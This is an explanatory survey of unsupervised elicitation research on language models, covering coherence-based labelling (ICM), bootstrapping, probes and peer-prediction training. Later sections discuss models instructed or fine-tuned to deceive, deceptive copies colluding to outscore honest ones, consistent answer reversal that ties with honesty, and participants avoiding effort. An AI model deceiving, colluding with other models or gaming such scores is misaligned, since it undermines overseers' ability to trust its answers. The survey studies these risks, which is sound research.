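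The last set is absurd but has the highest score. If every claim in the prompt has the label "True", the next "True" is very easy to predict, and the four contradictions lower the score by only 4 points. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

### The search for good labels

A set of 2,560 claims has 2^2560 possible sets of labels, far too many to compare. ICM therefore builds up one set gradually.

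1. Choose eight claims, label them at random, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, which may already have a label. Unlabelled claims that share a rule with labelled ones get a much higher chance of selection, for example 100 times higher.
3. Give the claim the label that the model finds most probable given all the other labels.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, compare the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
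5. Keep the change if it raises the overall score. If the score falls by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T).

At step n, the temperature T is 10/(1 + 0.99 ln n), with a minimum of 0.01. The search therefore has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at the first step, and a 2% chance at step 1,000. This lets it escape a bad start early on and makes it stricter later.

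Step 4 lets a correct new label replace an old mistake. When Wen and colleagues deliberately started with wrong labels on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, final accuracy fell only moderately. Results were nearly random when the search started with no labels. If every claim had a label at the start, whether random or the model's own first guess, the search often got stuck in a poor solution.

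### Accuracy compared with reference and crowd labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on three tasks, each with 2,048 to 2,560 training items. In GSM8K, the model marks solutions to school maths problems right or wrong; in TruthfulQA, it judges proposed answers; and in Alpaca, it chooses the more helpful and harmless of two replies. They used the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other two.

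| Source of training labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | – |
| One human annotator per item | – | – | 65.5% |
| Majority vote of ten GPT-4o answers | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |

Before training, the models scored 48%, 60% and 50%. ICM came within about a point of reference labels on the first two tasks and beat human annotators by 2.5 points on the third. The Alpaca comparison is slightly uneven, since the test labels came from a majority vote among four people and each human training label came from only one. It shows that coherent labels can be better than single, noisy human judgments, but careful human labels might be better than both.

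ICM labels are also more useful than their accuracy suggests. When Wen and colleagues prompted models with labels that had the same number of mistakes, but placed at random, the models did substantially worse. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which applies ICM to datasets such as OpinionQA, found the same in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes disrupt training less than random ones, but they also form a pattern that the model can learn.

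The model must already have the concept the developer wants. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the task pointed the model to this arbitrary preference. A weak model may lack even ordinary concepts. On two of the four datasets in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, the weakest model, OLMo-3-7B, did no better with ICM's labels than with no examples.

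In a larger test, Wen and colleagues used a faster variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies. They trained a reward model on these labels to predict which replies people would prefer, then used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another reward model scored this assistant the same on average as one trained with production-quality human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. When they tested the reward models themselves, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average than the one trained on ICM labels, and reached 66% accuracy on two hard test sets where most of the others were close to chance.

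### How much simpler methods recover

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested which parts of ICM produce the gains. The paper measured how much each method closed the gap between an untrained model and one that used reference labels. For example, if the untrained model scores 50% and the model that used reference labels scores 70%, a method that scores 65% has closed 75% of the gap.

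The paper's simplest method puts a few claims with random labels into the prompt. The labels contain no information, but the examples show the model what the task is and how to reply. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within one point of the accuracy reached with reference labels. On GSM8K, accuracy with random labels levelled off at about 61%, while reference labels raised it to about 68%.

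Bootstrapping can close most of the remaining gap. The model first labels some claims without examples. A program puts eight of those claims, four labelled true and four false, into a new prompt, and the model labels a fresh batch. The new labels then go into longer prompts or serve as training data. In the best version, the program also removes contradictions after each round. It finds the claim the model most confidently labels true and changes the labels that conflict with it.

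| Method | Gap closed by prompting | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping without contradictions | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Neither method searches for mutually predictable labels as ICM does, but bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability indirectly, because the model sees earlier labels when it chooses each new one. Consistency accounted for much of the improvement on some tasks. Fine-tuning on the model's first guesses, with contradictions removed, worked almost as well as fine-tuning on reference labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that closing most of the gap on such datasets is not a very demanding test.

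The comparison with ICM's published results isn't exact. The prompts in Wen and colleagues' code ended with a space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space improved results a little for the untrained model and more for prompts with random labels. ICM might also do better without it, but Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't get ICM to run reliably enough to check.

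### Leakage, failed reproductions and cost

The TruthfulQA result isn't label-free, because the consistency rule uses the reference labels. Wen and colleagues describe the rule as "two different answers cannot both be true". Shrivastava and colleagues explain that, in practice, it requires two answers to the same question to have the same predicted label if their reference labels match, and opposite predicted labels if they don't.

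One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers, so the rule forces them to share a label. A model that can identify Rome as Italy's capital can then label all four false, even if its prediction for Saint Petersburg is uncertain. The model would also give a low probability to all four being true, since only one city can be the biggest, and this makes the correct labels easier to find. The 90.9% score therefore overstates what ICM can do without reference labels, though it is unclear by how much.

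Shrivastava and colleagues also failed to reproduce ICM's results, even though they used the official code and settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. On a second task, guessing the gender of a blog's author, accuracy reached about 65% and then fell to 60%. A developer would need reference labels to stop the search at peak accuracy. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems. However, Wen and colleagues report that one of their co-authors replicated the findings with separate code and a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

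The search also takes a lot of compute. Checking one new label takes at least one pass through the model for every claim already labelled, so labelling n claims takes at least about n²/2 passes. That is about 33,000 passes for 256 claims, 3.3 million for 2,560, and 450 million for 30,000. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and four H200 processors, Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 claims. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 claims in about 40 minutes.

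Wen and colleagues' faster variant avoids this growth by splitting the claims into groups. For each group, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on all the other groups, then uses that copy to relabel the group. The labelled claims also no longer have to fit into a single prompt.

### The gap on larger training sets

Most published comparisons use about 2,000 training items. GSM8K and Alpaca each have more than ten times as many items with reference labels, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning experiments with about 30,000. Accuracy with reference labels rose by about ten points. The simple label-free methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy within two passes through the data.

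In these runs, the model labelled each new batch after training on the previous one, so its mistakes could feed back into later labels. Labelling all the data once, before training, prevented the collapse. But the extra data still did not help with bootstrapping or random-label prompts.

Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large fine-tuning runs teach a model something new, while label-free methods mainly bring out what it already knows. They didn't test ICM at this scale, so it might do better. Still, the finding that coherent labels nearly match reference labels comes from small training sets.

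### Features more noticeable than truth

These datasets also suit label-free methods unusually well because about half the claims are true, each has a definite answer, and no other feature stands out more to the model than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets that each lack one of these advantages.

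Canavan and colleagues tested linear probes and prompting methods, including bootstrapping. A linear probe scores a claim by taking a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model as it reads the claim. One type, contrast-consistent search (CCS), chooses the weights so that a claim gets confident, opposite scores when it is followed by "True" and by "False". Another uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which these two versions differ most. They didn't test any method that fine-tunes the model, and they used bootstrapping in place of ICM because it needs less compute. Their results show weaknesses in these signals but don't measure how a model trained on coherent labels would behave.

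Canavan and colleagues first tested the methods on data containing a pattern that they could pick up instead of truth. In one version of GSM8K, the prompt said that a professor favoured the answer given by one of two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation in one solution changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more noticeable to the model.

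The same thing happened with naturally occurring patterns. LIAR is a set of political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Given a prompt about accuracy, almost every method made predictions that matched political leaning better than accuracy. On a set of online comments, most methods' predictions matched toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even with a prompt about explicitness.

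Coherence does little to rule out labels that follow political leaning instead of truth. If the model can easily identify left-wing statements, labels that mark those statements true are easy to predict from one another. They also obey the usual logical rules, as long as they don't mark both sides of a contradiction true.

### Unbalanced sets and questions without an answer

The second challenge was a training set with unequal numbers of true and false claims. A developer without reference labels can't count the true claims, so they can't easily correct the balance. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training set from 0% to 100%. Compared with training on a balanced set, CCS and PCA probes did much worse when trained on only correct solutions, but as well or better when trained on only incorrect ones.

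The first result comes from a step before training, when each probe subtracts the average of the numbers recorded after "True" from those numbers, and does the same for "False". This removes the effect of the words. But if every claim in the training set is correct, "True" is always the right label, so the subtraction also removes the information about truth. By the same argument, a training set of only incorrect claims should cause the same damage, and Canavan and colleagues were surprised that it didn't.

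Bootstrapping could have a different problem with unbalanced data. In Shrivastava and colleagues' version, half of the examples in each prompt are labelled "False", and all of those labels are wrong if every claim is true.

Canavan and colleagues' third challenge is the closest to teaching a model when to hedge. They mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about what the law or government should do, which have no objectively correct label. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and intermediate scores to the political claims. To measure this, they computed

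relative confidence = ½V_m / [½V_m + ½V_p + ¼(μ_m − μ_p)²],

where V_m and V_p are the variances of the maths and political scores, and μ_m and μ_p are their averages. The result is close to 100% if the political scores cluster around the middle of the maths scores, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

Every label-free method scored below 60%, including some that were good at telling correct maths from incorrect. If the two averages are equal, a score below 60% means the variance of the political scores was more than two-thirds that of the maths scores. A user who saw only the scores would have little reason to trust the maths judgments more than the political ones.

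The methods failed in different ways. Some only learned to distinguish maths from politics, according to a summary by the same researchers, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). Bootstrapping ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture of topics is unrealistic, and that the sharp difference between the topics caused some of the failures. A mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions on one subject would be a fairer test of hedging.

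### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combines many probes, in the hope that some track truth even if the most noticeable pattern is something else. They built ensembles of 128 or 256 probes from either random directions or the main PCA directions. In the label-free version, they reversed each new probe's sign unless the probe agreed with the current ensemble on more than half of the training claims.

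The second remedy adds reference labels from a much easier task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. One version trains a single probe on the CCS objective for the hard claims and on the correct labels for the easy ones. Another combines the two remedies by giving more weight in the ensemble to probes that do well on the easy task. The remedy needs labels for the easy task but not for the hard claims.

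The ensembles of PCA probes followed factual accuracy more closely than political leaning on LIAR. But they failed to separate explicitness from toxicity in the online comments, and neither remedy worked reliably across the three challenges. The easy labels may not help enough because a probe can learn to compare numbers without learning to recognise false political statements.

Even the probes that Canavan and colleagues class as unsupervised received some help from reference labels. Such a probe can separate true claims from false ones without indicating which group is true, so for the evaluation the researchers treated as true whichever group gave the better result. A developer without labels would have to guess, and a wrong guess would reverse every judgment.

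### Coherence as regularisation

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation for why coherent answers might be more accurate. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under a model. This is the sum of the log-probability of the first answer, of the second given the first, of the third given the first two, and so on. ICM's mutual predictability is closely related, but it conditions each label on all the others, including those that come later.

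Their example concerns which sauces someone uses on burgers and fries. The model gives these probabilities to the possible combinations.

| | Burger: mayo | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fries: mayo** | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Fries: ketchup** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| **Fries: other** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Mayo is the least likely answer to each question separately, at 30%, compared with 35% for each alternative. But the joint probability of mayo for both is 30%, compared with only 17.5% for mustard for one and ketchup for the other. Maximising coherence therefore selects mayo for both.

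This choice has the best chance of getting both answers right, but it doesn't have the highest average accuracy, even if the model's probabilities are exactly correct. Answering mayo to both questions gets 30% of the answers right on average, while answering mustard to one and ketchup to the other gets 35%.

A coherent set of answers is also one with a short description. A set with joint probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to encode, so mayo on both takes 1.74 bits and mustard with ketchup takes 2.51. This connects coherence to regularisation, the practice of penalising complicated solutions so that a model doesn't merely memorise its training examples. Suppose a developer has N randomly chosen questions with reference answers, and a candidate set of answers takes L bits to describe. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its accuracy on all the questions differs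 from its accuracy on those N by at most

√[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

For example, if L is 100 bits and δ is 0.05, the difference is at most 32 percentage points with 1,000 reference answers and 10 points with 10,000. A more coherent set has a smaller L, so its measured accuracy more reliably predicts its accuracy on the rest.

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem is about which model to use when measuring description length. If a developer maximises accuracy on the labelled questions minus a penalty for description length, the guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that generated the data. They argue that a pretrained language model is the best available choice because it has learned from so much data.

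The theorem depends on several assumptions.

- The developer has some reference answers, as the N in the formula shows. Qiu and colleagues only conjecture that maximising coherence alone, without a term for accuracy on labelled questions, gives an equivalent result. Their reasoning is that pretraining has already taught the model from a great deal of human-written text.
- The joint probability of the answers must not depend on the order of the questions. This holds for exact Bayesian reasoning but only approximately for a language model that reads examples in a prompt.
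- The allowed chance of failure, δ, must be so small that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than L. If L is 100 bits, δ has to be far below 10⁻³⁰, so the theorem describes extraordinarily bad luck, not a typical training run.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that raising a lower bound on accuracy doesn't necessarily raise accuracy itself, and that they haven't compared coherence with other forms of regularisation.

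Their experiments show that searching for coherence can help somewhat. They had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct repeatedly answer 100 GSM8K problems with some of its earlier answers in the prompt. Over 40 rounds, its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires reference answers. On problems outside the set, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%. In early trials, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow pattern, so the final version drew half of its new answers using the initial prompt instead of the current one.

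### Why a coherent falsehood can win

Coherence measures how well answers fit together under the model, and a false set can fit together better than the true one. Suppose ten claims all come from a popular myth that the model has learned. The model gives each false label a probability of 0.9, given the earlier labels in its set. The correct labels are less familiar as a group, and each gets a probability of 0.7. The false set is then (0.9/0.7)¹⁰, or about 12, times as probable as the true one. With 20 such claims, it is about 150 times as probable. Adding questions that depend on the same misconception therefore increases the relative probability of the false set.

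Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining makes most false systems of belief incoherent, because they conflict with the many facts the model has learned. Their theory requires the true set of answers to be more coherent than the average set the model would produce. If this condition fails, the theory guarantees nothing. Even if it holds, a search for the most coherent set can choose a false one, because some false sets may be more coherent than the true one.

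One of their own experiments shows that searching for coherence can make answers to unrelated questions more alike. It measured the style of the answers, not their correctness. They gave 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones to Claude 3.5 Haiku and repeatedly resampled each answer with the others in view. They describe the setup as lightly cherry-picked. After many rounds, the scientific answers had taken on the style of the emotional ones. One called photosynthesis "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

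The risk is greatest for questions on which many people share the same wrong belief, because the model has learned from what they wrote. Shrivastava and colleagues give this as a reason not to expect simple label-free methods to bring out knowledge that humans lack. A logical rule can reject two incompatible answers about where the Eiffel Tower's iron came from, but not a single wrong answer that agrees with everything else the model believes.

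## Peer prediction: rewarding answers that help predict other answers

In peer prediction, several participants answer the same question separately, and each earns a reward based on how much its answer helps predict the others' answers. A search for coherent labels, by contrast, relies on one model's beliefs. Researchers first used peer prediction with people, for example in crowdsourcing, where many workers label data and nobody knows the right labels.

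Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser set out the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Suppose two people rate the same restaurant. Someone who had a good meal has some reason to think the other did too, so a report of "good" implies a certain probability that the other report is also "good". A program calculates this probability and scores it against the other person's actual report with a proper scoring rule. If each person expects the other to be honest, neither gains by lying. But the program needs the probability of each combination of reports in advance. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) points out that a later method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, doesn't need these probabilities.

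### Answers that are more common than people expect

Prelec introduced the Bayesian Truth Serum in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. A person who gives answer k then earns

log(x̄_k/ȳ_k) + α Σ_j x̄_j log(y_j/x̄_j).

Here x̄_k is the share of people who gave answer k, ȳ_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and y_j is this person's prediction of the share for answer j. The first term, the information score, is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted. The second, the prediction score, is highest when the person's predictions match the actual shares. The weight α balances the two.

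*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. The slides by Qiu and colleagues explain the idea with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, not the obvious 3. The people who set this problem for the SAT, an American college entrance test, in 1982 got it wrong. Suppose ten people answer as follows, with α set to 1.

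| Answer | People | Predicted share answering 4 | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5% | −0.25 | −0.32 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 3 | 20% | 1.38 | −0.03 | 1.35 |

A majority vote would choose 3. The Bayesian Truth Serum gives the higher score to 4, because 30% of people gave that answer and the geometric mean of their predictions for it was only 7.6%. People who see the trick can also guess that others will miss it, but those who miss it don't expect anyone to answer 4. The method would also reward a false rumour if 30% of people believed it and the rest had barely heard of it.

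### Source, target and expert

Participants in the version by Qiu and colleagues only answer the question. A separate model, called the expert, makes the predictions.

1. Several participants answer a question.
2. A program picks one participant as the source, whose answer it will score, and another as the target.
3. The expert reads three earlier questions with the target's answers, then the new question. The program records the probability that the expert gives to the target's exact answer.
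4. The program repeats this with the source's answers added to the prompt.
5. The source earns log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

The program does this for every pair of participants and every expert, and adds up the rewards each participant earns as a source. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a participant answers a question about the law of evidence with an invented rule about mind-reading specialists. Reading this answer lowers the expert's log-probability for another participant's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, so the first participant gets a reward of −16.4.

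The plain version of the algorithm also makes each participant its own target, so participants earn points for helping the expert predict their own answers. Such help is no evidence that an answer is true, yet it accounts for 24.3 of one participant's total of 33.8 in the illustration. The proofs of the theorems exclude these cases.

According to the slides, a separate expert makes the predictions because participants could exploit an early design in which they made them themselves. That design rewarded each participant for predicting the other's answer and for being hard to predict, so a participant could predict honestly and answer the question at random. With a separate expert, the participant's answer itself has to be informative. The expert can also earn a reward based on the log-probabilities it gives to the target's answer, but Qiu and colleagues didn't use that reward in their experiments.

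### A question with two answers

Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be "true" or "false", and two participants are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so their answers match 68% of the time. Before seeing the source's answer, the expert gives each target answer a probability of 0.5. Afterwards, it gives 0.68 to the answer that matches the source's. The source therefore scores ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.307 for a match and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.446 for a mismatch. Its average score is 0.68 × 0.307 − 0.32 × 0.446 = 0.066 nats, the unit of information when logarithms are natural.

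| What the participants do | What the expert assumes | Source's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | Both are honest | 0.066 |
| The source alone reverses its answers | Both are honest | −0.205 |
| The source always says "true" | The source's answer means nothing | 0 |
| Both reverse their answers | Both reverse their answers | 0.066 |

A constant answer can earn the highest possible reward for agreement, but it earns nothing under peer prediction because it doesn't help the expert predict the target's answer. If the expert hasn't yet learned that the source always answers "true", the source's reward is negative (−0.069).

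The last row shows that the score can't distinguish truth from a consistent reversal of it. When both participants reverse their answers, they still match 68% of the time. If only one participant reverses its answers, it can still get back to 0.066 if the expert learns to interpret each answer as its opposite. The words keep their usual meanings only because the models start out using them that way.

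If each participant independently reversed a random quarter of its answers, the average score would fall to 0.004, so training favors staying near the models' honest starting point. But copies of one model tend to change together. If both copies start reversing their answers to the same questions, they match as often as before and their score does not fall.

Participants who share the same errors can score higher than accurate ones. Suppose a popular belief gives the right answer to 60% of questions like this one, and each participant repeats it 95% of the time and otherwise says the opposite. Each participant is then right only 59% of the time, but their answers match 90.5% of the time. An expert whose predictions reflect this pattern would give them an average score of 0.38, more than five times the accurate participants' score.

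### What the two theorems require

The first theorem, which Qiu and colleagues adapt from work by Schoenebeck and Yu, assumes that all participants and experts share one prior, meaning they agree on how likely every combination of the participants' private answers is. If they receive their scores as payoffs, honest answers from the participants and honest probabilities from the experts form an equilibrium. No other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected payoff.

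The proof uses the fact that changing an answer can't add information about what the target believes. A lie, an omission or a constant answer can only preserve that information or lose some of it. Reversing every answer preserves all of it, so the reversed equilibrium ties with the honest one. In this theorem, "honest" means only that a participant reports what it believes. A participant that mistakenly believes the iron for the Eiffel Tower came from Australia is honest when it says so.

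Models trained on different data may not share a prior, and the second theorem allows for this. It assumes that the priors of n participants and m experts are independent draws from the same distribution. It also needs two limits, both on a logarithmic scale. Under any one prior, I₀ limits how much one participant's answer can change the probability of another's. Across priors, L₀ limits how much they can disagree about the probability of an answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, no one can gain more than ε by departing from honesty, as long as both n and m are at least

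[16(I₀ + L₀)/ε] × log[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ],

where |A| is the number of possible answers. The program must also average the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms, which is a small change from the steps above.

These numbers can be very large. For a question with four options, with I₀ and L₀ set to 1, δ to 0.05 and ε to 0.1, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. An ε of 0.1 is also a weak guarantee, since the reward for honesty in the two-answer example was only 0.066. Qiu and colleagues also mention an answer set containing all text of up to 1,024 characters, which would require about 1.6 million participants and as many experts at the same settings. The theorem supports the general idea that a large and varied group makes lying less rewarding, but it has little bearing on a group as small as the one in their training experiment, which had four participants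 and one expert.

### Restoring a model trained to deceive

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction as a training signal on 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas, including maths, law and medicine. They rewrote multiple-choice questions so that the models had to answer in their own words. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was told to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller.

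In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B started with an accuracy of 50.8%. Fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers reduced that accuracy. The experiment then tested whether DPO could restore it, using 120,000 pairs that each contained an answer with a high peer-prediction score and one with a low score.

| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after 6,400 steps of peer prediction | Share of the loss recovered |
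|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

Most of the improvement came in the first 1,600 steps, and accuracy never returned to its original level. For comparison, Qiu and colleagues built DPO pairs using a model judge that scored each answer from 1 to 10. Peer prediction with the 135-million-parameter expert did better than this method, whether the judge was the same small model or Mistral-7B, which is about 50 times larger.

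The experiment didn't include a model trained on reference answers, so it can't show how close peer prediction comes to ground-truth training. It also didn't measure calibration. One of the four participants was instructed to deceive, so many of the DPO pairs probably contained an honest answer and a deceptive one. A developer who knows which participant has those instructions could build such pairs without peer prediction, and a model trained on them would have been a useful comparison.

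Llama-3.1-8B could already produce the correct answers before it was trained to deceive. Qiu and colleagues note that peer-prediction training had little effect on the model without deceptive training. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can undo deception, but provides no evidence that it makes an honest model more accurate.

The training reward uses no reference answers, but choosing the expert can involve them. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several candidate experts on a small set of tasks with reference answers and keeping the best one, as they did in their experiments on detecting deception.

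### Small experts detect lies better than mistakes

In those experiments, Qiu and colleagues instructed copies of one model to be either honest or deceptive and tested how well the scores separated the two groups. They repeated this with participants of 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters and experts of 135 million to 7 billion. They measured the separation by fitting a logistic regression that predicts from a score whether the participant was honest. Fitting it requires knowing which participants were honest, so this is a labelled evaluation.

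Model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap widened and as more participants were added, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A weak juror has to rely on the witness more than a juror who can work out the answer alone, so an honest witness helps a lot and a dishonest one does much more damage.

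A separate test with many combinations of models gave less consistent results. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, the honest version of Qwen2.5-7B outscored the deceptive version on 79% of questions. With Qwen2.5-3B as the expert, it did so on only 44%, worse than chance. But Qwen2.5-7B was a good expert even for smaller participants. When it scored Qwen2.5-1.5B, the honest version came out ahead on 81% of questions. Size alone therefore doesn't predict which experts work well.

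For calibration, the scores' correlation with correctness matters more, because an honest model can still be wrong. Qiu and colleagues measured this correlation and also tested a method based on consistency between answers.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
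| 1B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction was the best of the three with small experts, but with the 7-billion-parameter expert, right answers tended to get lower scores than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues say that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome are always low. That could explain why the correlations here are small, but not why two of them are negative.

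Averaging scores and accuracy within each subject area produced stronger correlations. The correlation was 0.50 overall and at least 0.75 in mathematics, physics and biology, but it was 0.02 in humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A question about the Eiffel Tower's iron is much closer to general knowledge than to mathematics, so a developer shouldn't assume that peer prediction would reward the right answer to it.

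### When several participants deceive

The theorems cover a single participant departing from honesty on its own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't cover collusion, so they also ran tests in which one, two or three of the four participants were deceptive. All the participants were copies of Llama-3.1-8B.

With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceptive participant among the four scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored higher. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest participants generally scored higher, though results were mixed when three were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues also checked whether each participant would have scored better by switching between honesty and deception while the others stayed the same. With SmolLM-360M, honesty led to higher scores overall in every mix of honest and deceptive participants.

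These tests may understate the danger. The deceptive participants had the same kind of instructions but weren't told to agree on a particular lie. Models that learn from the reward could settle on the same lie over time, which would help the expert much more than several unrelated lies would.

Honest answers might also earn more just because they resemble each other and most participants are honest. To test this, Qiu and colleagues used equal numbers of honest and deceptive versions of three models. Small experts still did better than large ones. This was also true with MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being instructed to deceive.

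The slides leave two problems without a robust solution. The first is collusion, which a larger and more varied group may discourage, though this is only a heuristic. The second is a participant that has information nobody else has. If the others know nothing about the Forges de Pompey, naming it may not help the expert predict their answers, so the participant may have no reason to name it. Collaborative self-play creates this situation on purpose by giving its helpers different search tools.

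### When finding the answer has a cost

Even without collusion, participants can settle on answers that reveal very little. *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth* explains that if careful evaluation takes effort, peer prediction also has equilibria in which nobody makes that effort. The paper concerns people doing work such as grading each other's assignments, but penalizing models for searching creates the same problem.

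In the two-answer example, suppose a participant is right 80% of the time if it searches and 60% if it guesses. Each search carries a penalty of 0.02, errors are independent, and the expert knows who searched. The table shows one participant's average payoff.

| | The other searches | The other guesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant searches** | 0.046 | −0.013 |
| **Participant guesses** | 0.007 | 0.001 |

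Searching is worth the effort only if the other participant also searches, because a good answer gives little help in predicting a poor one. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to search, and also for both to guess. The reward is higher when both search, unlike in the agreement game where both helpers already recalled "Australia", but once two models have stopped searching, neither gains by starting again alone. The paper on costly evaluation considers addressing this with limited access to ground truth, which requires some labels.

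Participants can also avoid work by copying from a common source. *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* deals with crowd workers who paste in answers from a language model. Their answers match without any effort, so a simple peer-prediction score could reward them. In the paper's method, the person who commissioned the work also gets some labels from a language model, then measures how much the workers' answers agree beyond what those labels explain. This removes the influence of a source that the developer can identify and query, but it is harder to apply to a misconception that several models picked up from their training data.

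### Scoring a batch of judgments

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses peer prediction without changing any model's weights. A generator model answers questions, and three discriminator models judge whether each answer is correct. Their majority vote is the generator's feedback. The method then adjusts the models' output probabilities over several rounds.

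To reward a discriminator, a program splits a batch of questions into two groups. For each pair of discriminators, it counts how often in each group both output "correct" (a), both output "incorrect" (d), and the two disagreed in each direction (b and c). It then calculates the determinant ad − bc for each group and multiplies the two determinants. A discriminator's reward is the sum of these products over its peers. Suppose each group has four questions, and an honest pair would agree on all of them, judging two "correct" and two "incorrect" in each group.

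| What one discriminator does | Determinant in each group | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4 | 16 |
| Always says "correct" | 2 × 0 − 2 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Reverses every judgment | 0 × 0 − 2 × 2 = −4 | 16 |

Here a discriminator can reverse all its judgments without losing any reward, even if the others keep theirs, because the two minus signs cancel. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty maximises a discriminator's expected reward whatever the others do, but their proof allows such ties. Their results on learning avoid the problem by assuming that each model starts near a truthful policy and stays near it.

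The proof also assumes that the questions in a batch are similar, that each discriminator uses the same strategy on all of them, and that the discriminators' errors are independent once the truth is known. Chen and colleagues justify the last assumption by running the discriminators separately, but this doesn't make the errors independent if the models learned the same myth.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on discriminators with about seven billion parameters and compared it with four other methods that combine the same models by majority vote. The table also gives the accuracy of the best single discriminator before the game.

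| Dataset | Best discriminator alone | Best other voting method | Peer Elicitation Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
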